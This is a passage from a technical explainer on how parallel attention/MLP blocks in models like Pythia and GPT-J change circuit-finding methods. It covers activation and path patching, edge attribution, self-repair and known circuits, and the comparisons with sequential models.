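This gives the later MLPs no new information, since xₗ already contains a₀. But as more sublayers write to the stream, a₀ becomes a smaller part of it, while the separately normalized copy of a₀ stays the same size. After training, the model weighted this copy between 0.58 and 1 times as heavily as the stream. FAL's success therefore suggests that MLPs benefit from easy access to an early summary of the context.

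Kim and colleagues describe a₀ as an alternative to the missing signal. But adding a₀ in FAL+ lowers perplexity from 17.75 to 17.24 even though every same-layer connection is intact, so a₀ seems to provide a separate benefit that outweighs the loss from removing the connection.

Comparing FAL with FAL+ gives another estimate of how much the same-layer connection helps. Both supply a₀ to later MLPs, and they differ mainly in that only FAL+ also lets those MLPs read their own layer's attention. FAL's perplexity is 1.8% higher than FAL+'s at 774 million parameters and 0.8% higher at 1.5 billion. Both gaps are larger than the 0.3% gap between the ordinary sequential and parallel models, but all of these figures come from single runs.

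The ordinary sequential model also uses the latest attention output and reaches 17.75, so the worst result in the table, 21.34, doesn't show that this output is useless. The version that scored 21.34 normalizes it separately, which enlarges an output that may be small and gives it a fixed size in every layer. That may disrupt the MLP more than having no attention output at all.

FAL also gives MLP0 access to context, because a₀ is layer 0's own attention output. In Pythia, by contrast, MLP0 is a lookup table over tokens. But this difference alone can't explain FAL's advantage, because the model that kept only the layer 0 connection did worse than the fully parallel one.

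### Converting a sequential model

A third approach is to cut the connection in a trained model and then continue training. Sonkar and Baraniuk did this with two 24-layer models, RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, training the parallel versions for 72 hours on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. After fine-tuning on each of six GLUE tasks, the parallel RoBERTa averaged 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original, and the parallel BERT averaged 89.5, compared with 89.6.

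These scores show that a model can recover from conversion to the parallel design with a modest amount of training. They don't show that parallel models learn as well as sequential ones from scratch, since the converted models may have kept much of what they learned before conversion. The original RoBERTa had trained on 160 gigabytes of text, and the conversion used 20. Sonkar and Baraniuk attribute RoBERTa's larger drop to this difference.

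Besides the small attention outputs, Sonkar and Baraniuk offer another explanation for why the parallel design works. They assume that an MLP mainly stops the vectors at different token positions from becoming alike. To test this, they measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of token vectors in a layer. In a transformer without MLPs, it approached 1 within a few layers, meaning all the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. The parallel models kept the vectors apart as well as the sequential ones did.

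If an MLP only had to keep token vectors apart, it could work equally well with or without the latest attention output. The experiment shows that MLPs do this in both designs, but not that it is their main function. MLPs also recall athletes' sports in Pythia and multiply numbers in the modular addition model, and those tasks depend on which information they receive.

Zhang and colleagues converted a much larger model, though to a different design, their own "ladder" wiring. In this design, every sublayer reads the stream as it was before the previous sublayer wrote to it. Each MLP therefore runs without the output of its own layer's attention, as in a parallel block, and each attention module runs without the output of the previous layer's MLP.

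Before any retraining, applying this wiring to the upper 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered the average score on nine benchmarks from 56.1 to 41.7. Scores fell least on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, fell from 68% to 63%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out a solution, fell from 85% to 11%.

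After training on three billion tokens, the converted model's average rose to 57.6, slightly above the original's, and its mathematics score recovered to 87%. The original model didn't receive the same extra training, so part of the recovery may come from the new data. When Zhang and colleagues converted 20 layers instead of 16, the average after retraining was only 53.9. They had found that changing the lower layers can destroy knowledge that is hard to restore. Both results fit the earlier finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half of Llama build little on one another.

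Zhang and colleagues trained ladder models from scratch alongside the sequential and parallel ones. A ladder model lacks every edge that a parallel model lacks, as well as the edges from each MLP to the next layer's heads. Even so, its perplexity was slightly lower than the parallel model's at both sizes, 18.42 against 18.95 and 14.90 against 14.96. At 1.2 billion parameters, its perplexity was also lower than the sequential model's. The number of missing edges is therefore a poor guide to how well a trained model will perform.

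### Why equal loss does not mean equal circuits

Models trained without same-layer connections do almost as well as sequential models, but sequential models fail when those connections are cut after training. Cutting them measures how much one particular set of weights depends on the connections, not how well a model could do if it had been trained without them.

If a researcher cuts the same-layer connection from attention to the MLP in a trained sequential model, the neuron that recognizes "Barack Obama" stops firing, and any later component that uses its output fails too. A model trained with parallel blocks can still learn to recognize the name, but with a neuron in the next layer and through different edges.

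The experiments give a reason to expect some circuits to differ between sequential and parallel models. Cutting the same-layer connections in a sequential model does severe damage, so the model relies on them. Parallel models lack these connections yet predict text almost as well, so they must do some of the same work by other routes. The experiments don't identify which circuits are affected, and a circuit made only of heads in different layers, such as the two-head induction circuit, may not be.

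Models can also solve a task equally well with different algorithms, such as Clock and Pizza for modular addition, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal which algorithm each one uses.

Average loss can also hide differences in ability. Kim and colleagues' two models differ by about 0.003 units of loss per token. That gap could reflect an unnoticeable change in every prediction, or it could arise if the parallel model gave the correct token about a quarter less probability on 1% of tokens and the other 99% were unaffected. Circuit studies usually concern a narrow task that makes up a tiny share of ordinary text, so even a large difference on that task might not show up in the overall loss.

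## How circuit-finding tools must change for parallel blocks

A circuit-finding tool needs a graph of which components can feed which others. For a parallel model, this graph must leave out every edge from a head to the MLP in the same layer. The tool must also treat the layer's input as the MLP's input, since the residual stream has no state between the two sublayers to read or patch. A tool that assumes sequential blocks may still run on Pythia and return plausible numbers.

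### How TransformerLens represents the parallel block

TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and changing activations inside language models. Its setting for parallel blocks, `parallel_attn_mlp`, is off by default. The configuration page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, calls the design "a weird cursed thing done by GPT-J" and defines it by GPT-J's equation, in which attention and the MLP read the same normalized input. The library calls the residual stream entering a layer `resid_pre`.

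TransformerLens provides resid_mid, the residual stream after attention writes to it and before the MLP reads it, only for sequential models. A newer part of the library has a separate class for parallel blocks, and its documentation, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models as using this design. The class for ordinary blocks takes resid_mid from the input to the layer's second normalization. In GPT-NeoX, that input is resid_pre, so the ordinary class would wrongly return resid_pre as resid_mid.

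Some of the library's other functions can still give misleading results. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows the code for analyzing stored activations as it stood in June 2026. `decompose_resid` splits the residual stream into the outputs of the components that wrote to it. If the user asks for the MLP's input, it includes the current layer's attention output without checking `parallel_attn_mlp`, so for Pythia the result contains a vector that the MLP never received. `get_full_resid_decomposition` has the same problem, but with the attention output split by head. `accumulated_resid` tries to read `resid_mid`, which doesn't exist in Pythia, so it stops with an error.

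For a parallel model, the user can avoid the problem by asking for the attention module's input, which is the same stream.

### Activation patching

In a 12-layer sequential model, a researcher can patch 25 states of the residual stream: the embedding and the state after each of the 24 sublayers. A parallel model of the same shape has 13.

Researchers often patch the residual stream one state at a time to find where the information needed for an answer arrives. Suppose that patching the stream as it leaves layer 5 restores the right answer, but patching it as it enters layer 5 doesn't. In a sequential model, patching the state between attention and the MLP helps show which of them made the difference. In Pythia, which has no such state, researchers have to patch the outputs of the two sublayers separately.

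In a sequential model, the measured effect of patching a head's output includes the response of the MLP in the same layer. In a parallel model, that MLP's output stays the same, and the earliest response comes from the next layer. The changes from patching both sublayers of a parallel block therefore add up exactly in the layer's output, but not necessarily in the logits, because later layers are nonlinear.

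### Path patching

The running example in *How To Do Patching Fast* is patching the edge from the attention module to the MLP in a one-layer transformer. That edge doesn't exist in a one-layer parallel model.

The slower of the two ways to patch an edge from a head to an MLP is to rerun the model with the head's altered output, hold all other components at their original outputs, and record the MLP's input. Another run then gives the MLP this recorded input. In a parallel model, a head in the same layer as the MLP can't change that input, so the measured effect is exactly zero.

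The faster method adds the change in the head's output directly to the MLP's input. For an edge that exists, this gives the same result as letting the model compute that input. For an edge from a head to an MLP in the same layer of Pythia, the faster method creates a connection that the model lacks and then measures its effect. Path patching therefore exposes a false edge only if the model itself computes the receiving component's input.

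### Edge attribution patching and the false edge

Path patching every edge takes a very large number of runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a much faster approach that estimates the effect of a patch from gradients. For a component with output u on the original prompt and u′ on an altered prompt, the estimate is

(u′ − u) · ∂L/∂u

L is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. Backpropagation computes the gradient through the actual network, so only routes that exist contribute to it. This version works for parallel blocks without changes.

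Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores single edges. For the edge from u to a later component v, the formula is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Some implementations, such as AutoCircuit's edge attribution patching, subtract in the opposite order, but this doesn't change the ranking because they rank edges by the absolute value of the score.

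For an edge from u to v, the EAP formula combines a difference in u's output with a gradient at v's input. It omits the direct derivative of v's input with respect to u's output. For a real edge, v's input is a sum that includes u's output, so this derivative is the identity matrix and omitting it doesn't change the result. For a head and an MLP in the same parallel layer, the derivative is zero, but the formula still treats it as the identity.

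The "Barack Obama" example shows the result if we use a one-layer parallel model and lower the neuron's threshold from 1 to 0.5, so that the neuron is on even without the head's information. L is the third number in the stream as it leaves the layer. The original prompt is "Barack Obama" and the altered one is "Michelle Obama".

At the position of "Obama", the MLP reads (1, 0, 0) in both prompts. The head writes (0, 1, 0) in the first and nothing in the second, a change of (0, −1, 0). The neuron is on, so L rises by 1 for each unit added to the first or second number in the MLP's input, and the gradient there is (1, 1, 0). The score is therefore

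(0, −1, 0) · (1, 1, 0) = −1

The true effect is zero because the neuron outputs 0.5 for both prompts. The table compares the methods in the two designs with the same weights.

| Method | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| EAP score | −1 | −1 |
| Path patching by rerunning the model | −1 | 0 |
| Path patching by adding the change to the MLP's input | −1 | −0.5 |

In the sequential model, the neuron's output actually falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so all three methods are correct. In the parallel model, only rerunning gives the right answer. The last method changes the MLP's input to (1, −1, 0), which lowers the neuron's output from 0.5 to zero.

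In a real model, the false score is nonzero whenever the change in the head's output has a component along the gradient at the MLP's input. This is usually true if the head responds to the difference between the prompts and the MLP matters for the answer. Layer 0 of Pythia is especially affected because every head-to-MLP0 score is false.

A better gradient estimate doesn't solve the problem. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that EAP-IG produces more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, although circuits from actual activation patching were sometimes even better. In the example, the MLP's input is the same at every point, so EAP-IG also gives −1.

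Checking the finished circuit may not reveal the error either. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the model's behaviour when a researcher corrupts everything outside it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used EAP-IG on Pythia to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Such a test doesn't corrupt edges inside the circuit, so a false edge can't lower the circuit's faithfulness. But it makes the circuit larger and can bring in a head with no other role. Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to confirm the types of heads in their circuits.

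To avoid false edges, a tool has to build its graph in the right order. For a sequential layer, it connects all earlier components to the layer's heads, adds those heads to the list of earlier components, and then connects the updated list to the MLP. For a parallel layer, it connects the list to both the heads and the MLP before adding either to it.

A simple test of the graph is to add up the outputs of all the components that supposedly feed an MLP, plus any biases, and compare the total with the MLP's actual input. In the example, the total under a sequential graph is (1, 1, 0), but the parallel MLP's input is (1, 0, 0).

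For plain EAP, the scores of all edges leaving a head should also add up to the head's own score. In the parallel example, the head's own score is 0 because L doesn't read the number the head writes. The edge scores add up to −1, so one of them must be false.

EAP scores can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that attribution scores don't correlate with true patching scores, even though EAP recovered known circuits better than an older patching-based method. It is therefore worth patching the most important edges in both parallel and sequential models.

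### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures each component's contribution to the logits, excluding any effect through later components. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are a sum of these contributions if one treats the scale of the final normalization as fixed. The method works for both sequential and parallel blocks because every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. To explain why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", one can compare each component's contributions to the two logits.

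A last-layer head's direct contribution to the logits means different things in sequential and parallel models. In a sequential model, the head might add 1 to the correct logit directly but cause the last MLP to subtract 0.6, for a total effect of 0.4. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 1 and assigns the subtraction to the MLP. In a parallel model, the last MLP doesn't receive the head's output, so the head's direct contribution is its whole effect apart from changes to the final normalization.

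The logit lens, a related method that decodes a prediction from the residual stream partway through the model, also has fewer intermediate states to decode in a parallel model. One can still decode x + a(x), the sum of a Pythia layer's input and its attention output, but no component of the model takes that vector as input.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, so they can be the nodes of a more detailed circuit.

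For a parallel block, the transcoder must receive the layer's input, x. If the training code instead uses x + a(x), where a(x) is the attention output, it trains the transcoder on a vector the MLP never receives. A good fit wouldn't rule out this mistake, since x and x + a(x) can be very similar.

Because Pythia's MLP0 is a lookup table over tokens, researchers can test its transcoder on every possible input instead of a sample of text.

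Parallel blocks also change the routes between features. In a sequential model, a layer 3 feature can affect a layer 4 feature at a later token, because a head in layer 4 can move the information there before MLP4 reads the stream. In a parallel model, MLP4 doesn't receive what that head writes, so a layer 3 feature can affect layer 4 features only at its own token position and can't reach MLP features at later positions until layer 5. A tool that traces connections through heads must therefore include the heads in the layers between two features but exclude those in the receiving feature's layer.

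### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablated head, which can make an important head look unimportant.

In a 12-layer sequential model, MLP10, the heads in layer 11 and MLP11 can all respond when a head in layer 10 is ablated. In a parallel model, MLP10 can't, so the earliest response comes from layer 11. If the ablated head is in layer 11, MLP11 can still respond in the sequential model, but only the final normalization can respond in the parallel model.

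After a head is ablated, other heads can start compensating equally early in parallel and sequential blocks, because heads in the same layer never receive each other's output in either design. In GPT-2 Small, for example, ablating the heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task causes backup heads in later layers to copy it instead, which doesn't require a same-layer connection.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia (160M, 410M and 1B), GPT-2 (Small, Medium and Large) and Llama 7B. They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on unrelated text. For the Pythia models and GPT-2 Small and Medium, they generally used a million tokens from the Pile.

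They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is its contribution as measured by direct logit attribution:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was greatest.

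Many later-layer heads in both Pythia and GPT-2 showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied so much between heads and tokens that Rushing and Nanda give no overall figure. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the direct effect had no clear correlation with the change in the logit.

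### Repair by the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia 1B, where no later head or MLP can respond. The final normalization causes it. Write S for the number by which the normalization divides the stream, and S′ for its value after the ablation. For a last-layer head in a parallel model,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

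Removing a head tends to reduce the stream's norm, so S′ is smaller than S and the normalization amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss.

For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head had its greatest direct effect. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with zeros rather than with its output on other text, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens. Zero ablation therefore makes this kind of repair more common.

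Averaged across many layers and models, the final normalization restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of the total self-repair, but they calculated it relative to the direct effect. If all sources together restored 60% of the direct effect, for example, the normalization would account for half of the repair. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% because the unrestricted averages were extreme. They treat the result as a rough indication.

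### Repair by later components

Rushing and Nanda give no corresponding percentage for later heads and MLPs, but they found that a few neurons in the last MLP can do much of the repair. Many of these neurons normally cancel part of the head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is removed. For one head in Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron made up for 10% of the direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

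The neurons that help repair the effect of an ablation vary from text to text. After ablating a layer 10 head in Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in the last MLP that contributed most to the repair on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

These results don't separate the effects of the two block designs. Rushing and Nanda don't compare parallel models with sequential ones as groups, and the model families differ in other ways. For instance, Pythia was trained on the Pile, but GPT-2 wasn't. Rushing and Nanda's neuron experiments also measured how the last MLP responded to heads in earlier layers, and an MLP can respond to those heads in either design.

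Heads in the last layer of GPT-2 would provide a more direct test. Any repair beyond the effect of the final normalization would have to come from that layer's MLP, through the connection that Pythia lacks. Rushing and Nanda's method already separates repair by the normalization from repair by later heads and MLPs, so it could measure the MLP's repair on its own.

Self-repair also complicates comparisons between circuits. If ablating a head does less damage in GPT-2 than ablating a similar head in Pythia, the head may be less important in GPT-2, or the MLP in the same block may be compensating. Path patching the head's direct route to the logits, with the final normalization held fixed, excludes this compensation. But it measures only the direct effect, so a head that works mainly by feeding later components would look unimportant.

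## Circuits found inside GPT-J and Pythia

A circuit from a sequential model can exist unchanged in a parallel one unless it uses the same-layer connection. The best evidence on which circuits use this connection comes from three behaviours that researchers first traced in GPT-2 models: choosing between two names, comparing years and recalling facts.

### Choosing the right name

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described GPT-2 Small's circuit for this task in 2022. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend less to "John"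 and copy "Mary".

Tigges and colleagues looked for this circuit in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout 300 billion tokens of training. They also studied the greater-than task, subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". By the end of training, all the models except the smallest performed about equally well on each task.

The relevant heads appeared at similar points in training, whatever the size of the model.

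| Head type | Effect on the prediction | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | continues a repeated phrase | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | raises the next item in a sequence | at about the same time |
| Name mover | copies a name from earlier in the text | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | lowers a repeated word that the model already expects | 2 to 8 billion tokens, at varying speeds |

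The Pythia models learned the greater-than task immediately after their induction heads formed, and the indirect object identification (IOI) task as their name mover heads formed or shortly afterwards. The timing may be similar across models because they were all trained on the same data. It doesn't seem specific to one training run, since *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints across random seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia.

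Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost that role while a head in layer 11 took on more of it.

The algorithm stayed the same despite these changes. For each of its three steps, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads they had assigned to it and divided the effect by the total effect of all heads that could act at that point. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the last step, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. These are shares of the effect of attention heads alone, so they don't measure how much the MLPs contribute.

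Tigges and colleagues found two differences between Pythia's circuits and GPT-2 Small's. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2, which hurts performance, but in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name. Pythia 160M's circuit also uses induction heads instead of duplicate-token heads. The parallel block can't explain the lack of duplicate-token heads, because larger Pythia models have the same block and do use them.

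### The channel between inhibition heads and name movers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how the inhibition heads pass their signal to the name movers. They first tried the standard composition score, which compares the weight matrices of two whole heads, but it was too noisy to pick out pairs known to interact. They therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's combined value-and-output matrix into 64 parts:

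W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part reads one direction of the residual stream, u, and writes to one direction, v, with strength s.

In GPT-2 Small, one of the 64 parts of an inhibition head matched the name mover's query weights far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts. To test whether these parts mattered, Merullo and colleagues measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the best-matching part of one inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7% to 14%.

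They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a scaled copy of the direction v. Changing the scale switched the name mover's attention between the first and second names, regardless of what the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position in the list, not the name itself.

In Pythia 160M, path patching found one inhibition head that feeds a name mover, again mainly through a single part. An induction head feeds the same part through its values. The table lists the heads Merullo and colleagues examined in each model, written as layer.head.

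| Role | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the repeated name | 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.11 (induction) |
| Inhibits the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6.6 |
| Copies the other name | 9.9 | 9.5 |

This agrees with Tigges and colleagues' finding that Pythia 160M uses induction heads for the first step. Merullo and colleagues also added the dominant part of head 6.6 from the fully trained model to the same head at earlier checkpoints, which strengthened inhibition. Subtracting that part weakened inhibition.

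The evidence for Pythia is weaker than for GPT-2. Pythia uses rotary positions, so one can't calculate how well an earlier head's output matches the query and key matrices just by multiplying them together. The evidence for the link from head 6.6 to head 9.5 therefore comes only from interventions in the running model. The link from 4.11 to 6.6 goes through the values, so it also shows up in the weights. Sequential models with rotary positions, such as Llama, have the same problem.

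### Why circuits made of heads carry over

Edges between heads always cross layers, so the parallel block removes none of them. In Pythia 160M, the longest IOI chain known from these studies consists of a previous-token head, the induction head in layer 4, the inhibition head in layer 6 and the name mover in layer 9.

The parallel block could still disrupt this circuit if the heads depended on MLPs that read the same layer's attention output. This dependence seems weak for IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that MLPs in a 24-layer GPT-2 model play almost no part in IOI or in a task about the colours of objects. GPT-2's heads read names largely through MLP0, but a parallel MLP0 can also provide this information because it needs only the current token to compute it.

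This argument shows that a parallel model can contain the circuit, and the Pythia studies show that training produces it. The argument doesn't imply that parallel and sequential models will use the same number of heads or put them in the same layers, and it doesn't extend to tasks that depend mainly on MLPs. Tigges and colleagues describe subject-verb agreement and the pronoun task as dominated by MLPs in Pythia, as in earlier models, but they don't report which heads provide input to those MLPs.

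### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

The greater-than task is a better test of the same-layer connection, because heads find the relevant year and MLPs do the comparison. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For this prompt, they added up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above 32 and subtracted those of the endings up to 32. Across 10,000 prompts with various start years, the average difference was 81.7 percentage points.

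They traced the circuit backwards from the logits using path patching, replacing components' outputs with those from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. Almost every year is later than 01, so a component that normally helps to rule out early years stops doing so. The strongest direct contributions came from MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9. MLPs 10 and 11 depended mainly on earlier MLPs, while MLPs 8 and 9 also depended on attention heads.

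These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year and copy them. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 then raise the logits of later years. MLP 8 works mostly through the other three MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, and patching its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%.

The next table sorts the head-to-MLP edges in this part of the circuit by where the heads are.

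| Receiving MLP | Heads in earlier layers | Heads in the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 | 8.8, 8.11 |
| MLP 9 | none | 9.1 |

Three of the seven edges connect a head to the MLP in the same layer, a connection that can't exist in a parallel model. Such edges make up only 15% of all possible head-to-MLP edges in a model of this shape. Seven edges are too few for a reliable percentage, but the three same-layer edges are direct evidence that a sequential model uses this connection for this task.

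In a parallel model with the same wiring minus those three edges, MLP 8 would still receive the start year from four heads in layers 5 to 7. MLP 9 would lose its only direct input from a head in the circuit, but it would still read MLP 8's output. From layer 9 on, the MLPs could also read heads 8.8 and 8.11, so the year would reach all four MLPs. How well the model would perform is unknown, because Hanna and colleagues didn't patch the three edges as a group.

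The earlier part of the circuit has no detected same-layer edges. The heads that copy the year receive it mainly through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. One of those layer 0 heads feeds MLPs 1 to 3, which are all in later layers. MLP0 doesn't depend on any heads, even though GPT-2's design would allow it to, so running MLP0 in parallel with attention would lose nothing here.

When only this full circuit ran on the real prompts and everything else ran on the 01 prompts, the probability difference was 71.5 points. Hanna and colleagues had set aside the part of the circuit that feeds the heads' queries, leaving those inputs intact.

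### What later work found in GPT-2

Later studies support the choice of heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) ablated every head in GPT-2 Small except the seven above and one more in layer 6, and left all the MLPs in place. The model kept 98.9% of its performance. This confirms that the heads are sufficient, but the experiment doesn't test the three same-layer edges, because the intact MLPs could read the heads' outputs through any edge.

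It is less clear what the MLPs compute. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* analyzes GPT-2 Small with cross-layer transcoders, which use sparse features to predict the outputs of an MLP and all later MLPs. Some features became active before the larger numbers in a series and promoted late years. But unlike the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found, several of these features promoted much the same years for every start year, so one could promote 62 as an ending even after a start year of 90. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, so other prompts might have led to different ones.

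In the 24-layer GPT-2 model, *Circuit Component Reuse* describes a circuit with more layers between heads and MLPs. Heads in layers 5 and 6 write to heads in layers 7 to 14 and to MLPs 14 and 15. These in turn write to MLPs 17 to 23. Every head-to-MLP step in this description crosses at least two layers. A sequential model can apparently solve the task without relying much on same-layer edges, perhaps because a deeper model has more layers to place the heads early.

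### Greater-than in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues also ran greater-than on Pythia, but they describe only the IOI circuit step by step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison in a later study, *Beyond Patching*. They ranked heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M on twelve tasks without altered prompts. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each component's weights over many paraphrases, and gave high scores to components whose gradients pointed in consistent directions.

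The table lists their components for numerical comparison in Pythia 160M beside those in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. The two models have the same shape, but heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so only the layers can be compared.

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | heads 1 and 5 | heads 0 and 9 |
| 6 | head 9 | none listed |
| 7 | head 10 | head 6 |
| 8 | heads 8 and 11, MLP | heads 6 and 9 |
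| 9 | head 1, MLP | none listed |
| 10 | MLP | MLP |
| 11 | MLP | MLP |

The heads occupy roughly the same layers in both models. In GPT-2, layers 8 and 9 contain both listed heads and listed MLPs. In Pythia, the last listed head is in layer 8 and the first listed MLP is in layer 10, so every listed head can feed every listed MLP. This gap is consistent with a parallel model needing to finish collecting the year before it starts the comparison.

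However, the match with the prediction may be partly due to the method. It ranks components, not the edges between them, so it doesn't establish that these heads feed these MLPs. MLPs 8 and 9 may also contribute in Pythia without scoring high enough to be listed. In GPT-2, the same method finds only two heads for this task, while path patching finds seven. A component's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

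Head 9 in layer 5 has some independent support, because Tigges and colleagues identified it as Pythia 160M's main successor head for most of training. A successor head raises the logit of the number after the start year, which is a valid answer, and can do so without any MLP after it. In GPT-2's circuit, the heads raise the logit of the start year itself, and the MLPs do the comparison. Pythia may therefore divide the task differently between heads and MLPs, but testing this would require path patching each listed head into the later MLPs.

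### Factual recall in GPT-J

The earliest detailed evidence on factual recall in a parallel model comes from attempts to edit the facts stored in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that changes thousands of facts at once. The paper's equations for GPT-J use the parallel form, x + a(x) + m(x).

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. This method disrupts the model's processing of the subject, such as "Michael Jordan", then restores the model's internal state at one layer and measures how much the correct answer recovers. They focused on the subject's last token and repeated the test with the MLPs there disabled. This greatly reduced the recovery at early layers but had less effect after layer 8, so they chose to edit MLPs 3 to 8.

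In this account, early attention gathers the parts of the subject's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 3 to 8 take the result as input and add facts about the subject. Later attention heads then carry the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

MEMIT first finds the change to the residual stream after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, in order. The first MLP supplies a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on, so the six shares are about equal. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each edit, because the edit changes the input to later layers.

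After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. These results show that the six MLPs can hold new facts, but they don't prove that the original facts were stored only there.

Because GPT-J is a parallel model, MLP 3 receives attention output only from heads in layers 0 to 2. In a sequential model, it would also receive the output of the heads in layer 3. If MLP 3 in GPT-J already recalls facts about people with two-part names, the model must have begun to combine the parts of those names within its first three layers.

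The extra step doesn't seem to push recall to a later part of the network. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) applied MEMIT to layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and to layers 5 to 10 in the sequential LLaMA. The comparison is rough because these ranges are settings for an editing method and the models differ in much more than their blocks. Meng and colleagues also found a range of critical MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which is sequential.

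*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) later tested how safely these layers can be edited by making MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another instead of in a single batch. The edits increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts, and GPT-J eventually suffered sudden, severe forgetting. GPT-2 XL lost performance more gradually. MEMIT still performed better than an older method that edits only one layer, which the study tentatively attributes to facts being spread over several layers.

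### Factual recall in Pythia 2.8B

Google DeepMind's study of athletes found the same order of steps in Pythia 2.8B, with more detail about the components.

| Step | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the name | early attention | heads in layers 0 and 1 |
| Look up facts | MLPs 3 to 8 | MLPs 2 to 6 |
| Read out the answer | later attention | later heads, including head 20 in layer 16 |

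A reduced model with only the five MLPs, given the two names as input, produced the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset. The team also cut each connection between these MLPs by replacing what the earlier MLP passes to the later one with its average, without changing what either passes to the heads that read out the sport. Cutting these connections, especially those from MLP 2, hurt performance, which suggests that the MLPs build on one another's results.

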